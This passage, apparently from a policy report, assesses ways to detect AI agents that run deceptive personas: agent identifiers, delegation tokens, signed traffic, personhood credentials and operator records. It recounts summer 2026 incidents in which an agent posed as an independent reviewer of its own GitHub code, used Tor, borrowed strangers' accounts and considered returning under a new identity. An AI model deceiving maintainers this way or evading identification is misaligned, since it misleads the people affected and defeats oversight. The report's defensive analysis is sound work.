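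The disagreement matters less for personas, because one controller with two accounts deceives a maintainer whether it is an agent or a human. A service can therefore look for links between accounts, such as a shared device or network address, without determining which kind of controller they have. It will still make mistakes, since colleagues in one office may share an address. A security engineer in the study warned that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded", and that rules people wrote for known attack patterns had worked better.

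The study is better evidence of what practitioners believed than of what works. Bollinger and colleagues completed it in twelve weeks, and its section on technical traces draws on only four interviews. They call their framework exploratory and say they had no confirmed incident to test it against. The study is dated 23 June 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents created their first administrator accounts, and Bollinger and colleagues have yet to test their signals on that summer's incidents.

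### Identifiers for agents

A service could ask agents to identify themselves instead of guessing. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each *instance* of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, which is close to what this report calls a run. The identifier would come with information about the instance, such as the organisation that runs it, the incidents it has caused and the other instances it has created.

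The identities agents use now don't reliably show which agent is acting. A user account doesn't distinguish between two agents working for the same user, and a token for one service doesn't identify its holder at another. Some programs include an AI system's name in their requests, but anyone can copy that name.

An identifier is trustworthy only if it withstands three attacks. An attacker could alter it on its way to the service, which ordinary web encryption prevents. An attacker could also invent an identifier and attribute it to a respectable company, which the company can prevent by digitally signing its identifiers. Finally, an attacker could copy a genuine identifier and attach it to a different agent. Preventing this requires a verifiable link between the identifier and everything the agent sends. Chan and colleagues suggest creating that link by adapting existing standards for tracing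 the origin of digital content.

If GitHub had shown these identifiers in July, the maintainer could have seen that the contributor and the "independent" reviewer had the same one, and that the review therefore came from the run that wrote the code. None of the other proposals would have exposed the deception as directly.

An identifier on the agent's requests would have worked only if the agent could not leave it off. AISI could have added one to each request as it left the network, but Tor would have got around this by encrypting requests before they reached the network's edge. A relay on another company's servers would also have sent its requests without the identifier.

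### Delegation and signed traffic

An identifier tells a service which agent it is dealing with but not what the agent may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding the user's permission, using the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token describing the user.
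2. The user registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token describing itself.
3. The user signs a third token, the *delegation token*, which refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do and until when.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, which checks them before granting access.

AISI could have signed a delegation token that let its agents download tools from GitHub but not open accounts or post comments. GitHub would then have had grounds to refuse the sign-ups, but it would still have had to read and apply the restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that services enforce the limits in such schemes.

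South and colleagues suggest that AI companies could act as identity providers for their own agents. Organisations that run agents on their own machines could use their internal login systems. Either way, a service has to decide which providers to trust, because a dishonest operator could vouch for its own agents. Even an agent with a valid token to post comments could use it to post a false review.

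*Web Bot Auth*, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has a narrower aim. An operator signs its agents' web requests with a secret key and publishes a matching key so that websites can check the signatures. A valid signature shows that the request came from somebody who holds the secret key. But if all of an operator's agents share one key, a website can recognise the operator but not the run. Both July accounts would have appeared to belong to AISI, and that alone would have made the review look suspicious.

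By autumn 2026, companies had developed several protocols of this kind for shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which users sign what they have authorised. Researchers are still correcting weaknesses in these protocols. For example, one proposed addition to Google's would make each authorisation valid only once.

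Shopping is a favourable case because an agent that wants to buy something has a reason to identify itself, and a shop can refuse an order without proof. An agent inventing a person has a reason not to identify itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats how the parties that deal with agents could encourage or enforce the use of identifiers as an open research question. Among other things, it suggests giving agents channels separate from other traffic.

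### Credentials for people

Adler and colleagues propose giving credentials to people instead of agents. A *personhood credential* shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Governments or other trusted organisations would issue the credentials, and each issuer would give a person at most one. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography.

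When the holder signs up for a service, a mathematical technique called a *zero-knowledge proof* confirms that the credential is valid without revealing it. The proof can also confirm that the holder hasn't used the credential with that service before. The issuer doesn't learn where people use their credentials, and two services can't tell that they share a customer, even if they cooperate.

AISI's agent could not have obtained a credential of its own. If GitHub had required one, the agent would have needed a real person's credential or account, and agents repeatedly borrowed strangers' accounts that summer. Adler and colleagues expect some people to sell access by verifying accounts and handing them to AI systems. They propose regular re-checks and limits on how many accounts each credential can open.

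Those limits work better against large numbers of accounts than against a pair. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one becomes too powerful, and they suggest that a website might allow three accounts per credential. With four issuers, one person could have 12 verified accounts on the same site. That cap would hamper someone trying to run thousands of accounts, but the deception on GitHub needed only two. Even with one account per credential, that person could have four. To guarantee one account per person, a site would have to accept only one issuer, which Adler and colleagues consider risky for civil liberties.

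A credential would be more useful after a deception came to light. AISI's agent considered returning under a new identity. If it had, a site that had suspended the credential behind the first account could have refused to verify another account with the same credential.

### Why a missing identifier reveals so little

Most website sign-ups come from people, who have no agent identifier, so an agent that omits its identifier looks like any other new user. The proposals for identifiers, delegation and signed traffic let honest operators prove something about their agents, but they don't give a service any way to notice an agent that doesn't identify itself.

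Chan and colleagues suggest that services could admit agents that have no identifier but limit how quickly they can act. This could slow an agent that makes thousands of payments. It would have made little difference on GitHub, where the agent needed only a pull request and a few comments.

Adler and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply, based on an economic theory in which voluntary disclosure "unravels". If agents with trustworthy owners can easily prove that their owners are trustworthy, they will, and everyone will start to distrust agents that don't. This could work where people know they are dealing with an agent. But the GitHub reviewer claimed to be an independent developer, so nobody would have expected proof of an owner.

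The theory applies better to personhood credentials, because an honest human could be expected to have one. But nearly all honest people would have to use them. Suppose 1,000 new accounts include 10 deceptive ones, none of which has a credential. If 10% of the honest users have credentials, only about 1% of the accounts without one are deceptive. If 90% have them, the figure is still only 9%. It reaches one half when 99% of honest users have credentials, and below that level, a service that treats a missing credential as grounds for suspicion will mostly suspect honest users.

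### Privacy, anonymity and access

The harm would fall largely on those innocent people. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. People who have no credential, or prefer not to use one, may have their writing dismissed. A hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials. Some people may also speak less freely because they don't believe the system is anonymous.

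Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can store very little personal information and submit to audits, and that having a choice of issuers limits each one's power. They also suggest that services could keep credentials optional and offer extra features to people who use them. This would exclude fewer people, but it would make a missing credential even less informative.

Proponents' strongest argument for a credential that reveals no name is that it would be far less intrusive than a passport, which websites may start demanding if AI-driven deception overwhelms them. This is persuasive for a site that would otherwise ask for a passport, but a credential would be a new burden at a site that now asks only for an email address.

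Agent identifiers can also expose the people behind the agents. Anyone who receives an identifier that names the user can pass it on, so it may spread further than intended. Chan and colleagues would include the user's identity only in high-stakes cases, such as work with critical infrastructure, and would show different details to different parties. With delegation tokens, the identity provider could track which services an agent visits. South and colleagues suggest in response that the provider could give the agent a different pseudonym for each service. They also discuss digital credentials that users can present without a central provider, although these are harder to deploy at scale.

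Protections like these make personas harder to detect. In July, the agent used GitHub, email and a file-transfer service to pressure the same project. If it had used a different pseudonym on each service, GitHub could still have linked its two accounts, but the maintainers could not have linked the friendly emails to the person who had submitted the code. A system that allowed them to make that link would also let companies track ordinary people across sites.

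### What the operator knows

An operator with good records doesn't need the applicant to prove anything, because it can see the run that filled in the form. Its knowledge differs from the service's in several ways:

| Question | The service | An operator with complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Did an agent open this account? | Rarely certain | Yes |
| Does one run control both accounts? | Only if the accounts share something visible | Yes |
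| Did anyone approve the account? | No | Yes, from the declared list |
| What has the account posted? | Everything on its own platform | Whatever the run sent |
| Who has used the account since the run ended? | It sees the activity but may not know who is responsible | Only if another of its own runs used the account |

In the July case, AISI told GitHub about the agents' activity before publishing its report, and GitHub confirmed that some of it had broken the platform's terms of service. The two then worked together to notify the users whom the agents had contacted, because GitHub could reach them and AISI could explain what had happened.

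An operator can share some of what it knows with a service at sign-up, without waiting for a new standard, through the email addresses it uses to monitor its agents' sign-ups. An address such as run-417@agents.example.org shows the service which organisation to contact, and two accounts opened by the same run would have the same address or similar ones. This works only if the operator blocks its agents from using other email providers.

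The operator's view doesn't help with accounts that an agent borrowed instead of creating, unless the operator also tracks how its agents use credentials. Nor does it help if the operator is running the deception or doesn't know that the agent exists. Bollinger and colleagues note that when an agent runs entirely on someone's own machine, a report from a person who dealt with it may be the only evidence available to outsiders. The student's warning on GitHub was such a report.

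Even when nobody knows who is behind an account, a service can limit what new accounts can do. PyPI removed the malicious package uploaded in Anthropic's test, but only after some systems had run it. If PyPI had held the new account's first upload for a few hours while its security systems checked it, the package might never have reached anyone. Honest newcomers would also have to wait, but would not have to prove who they were.
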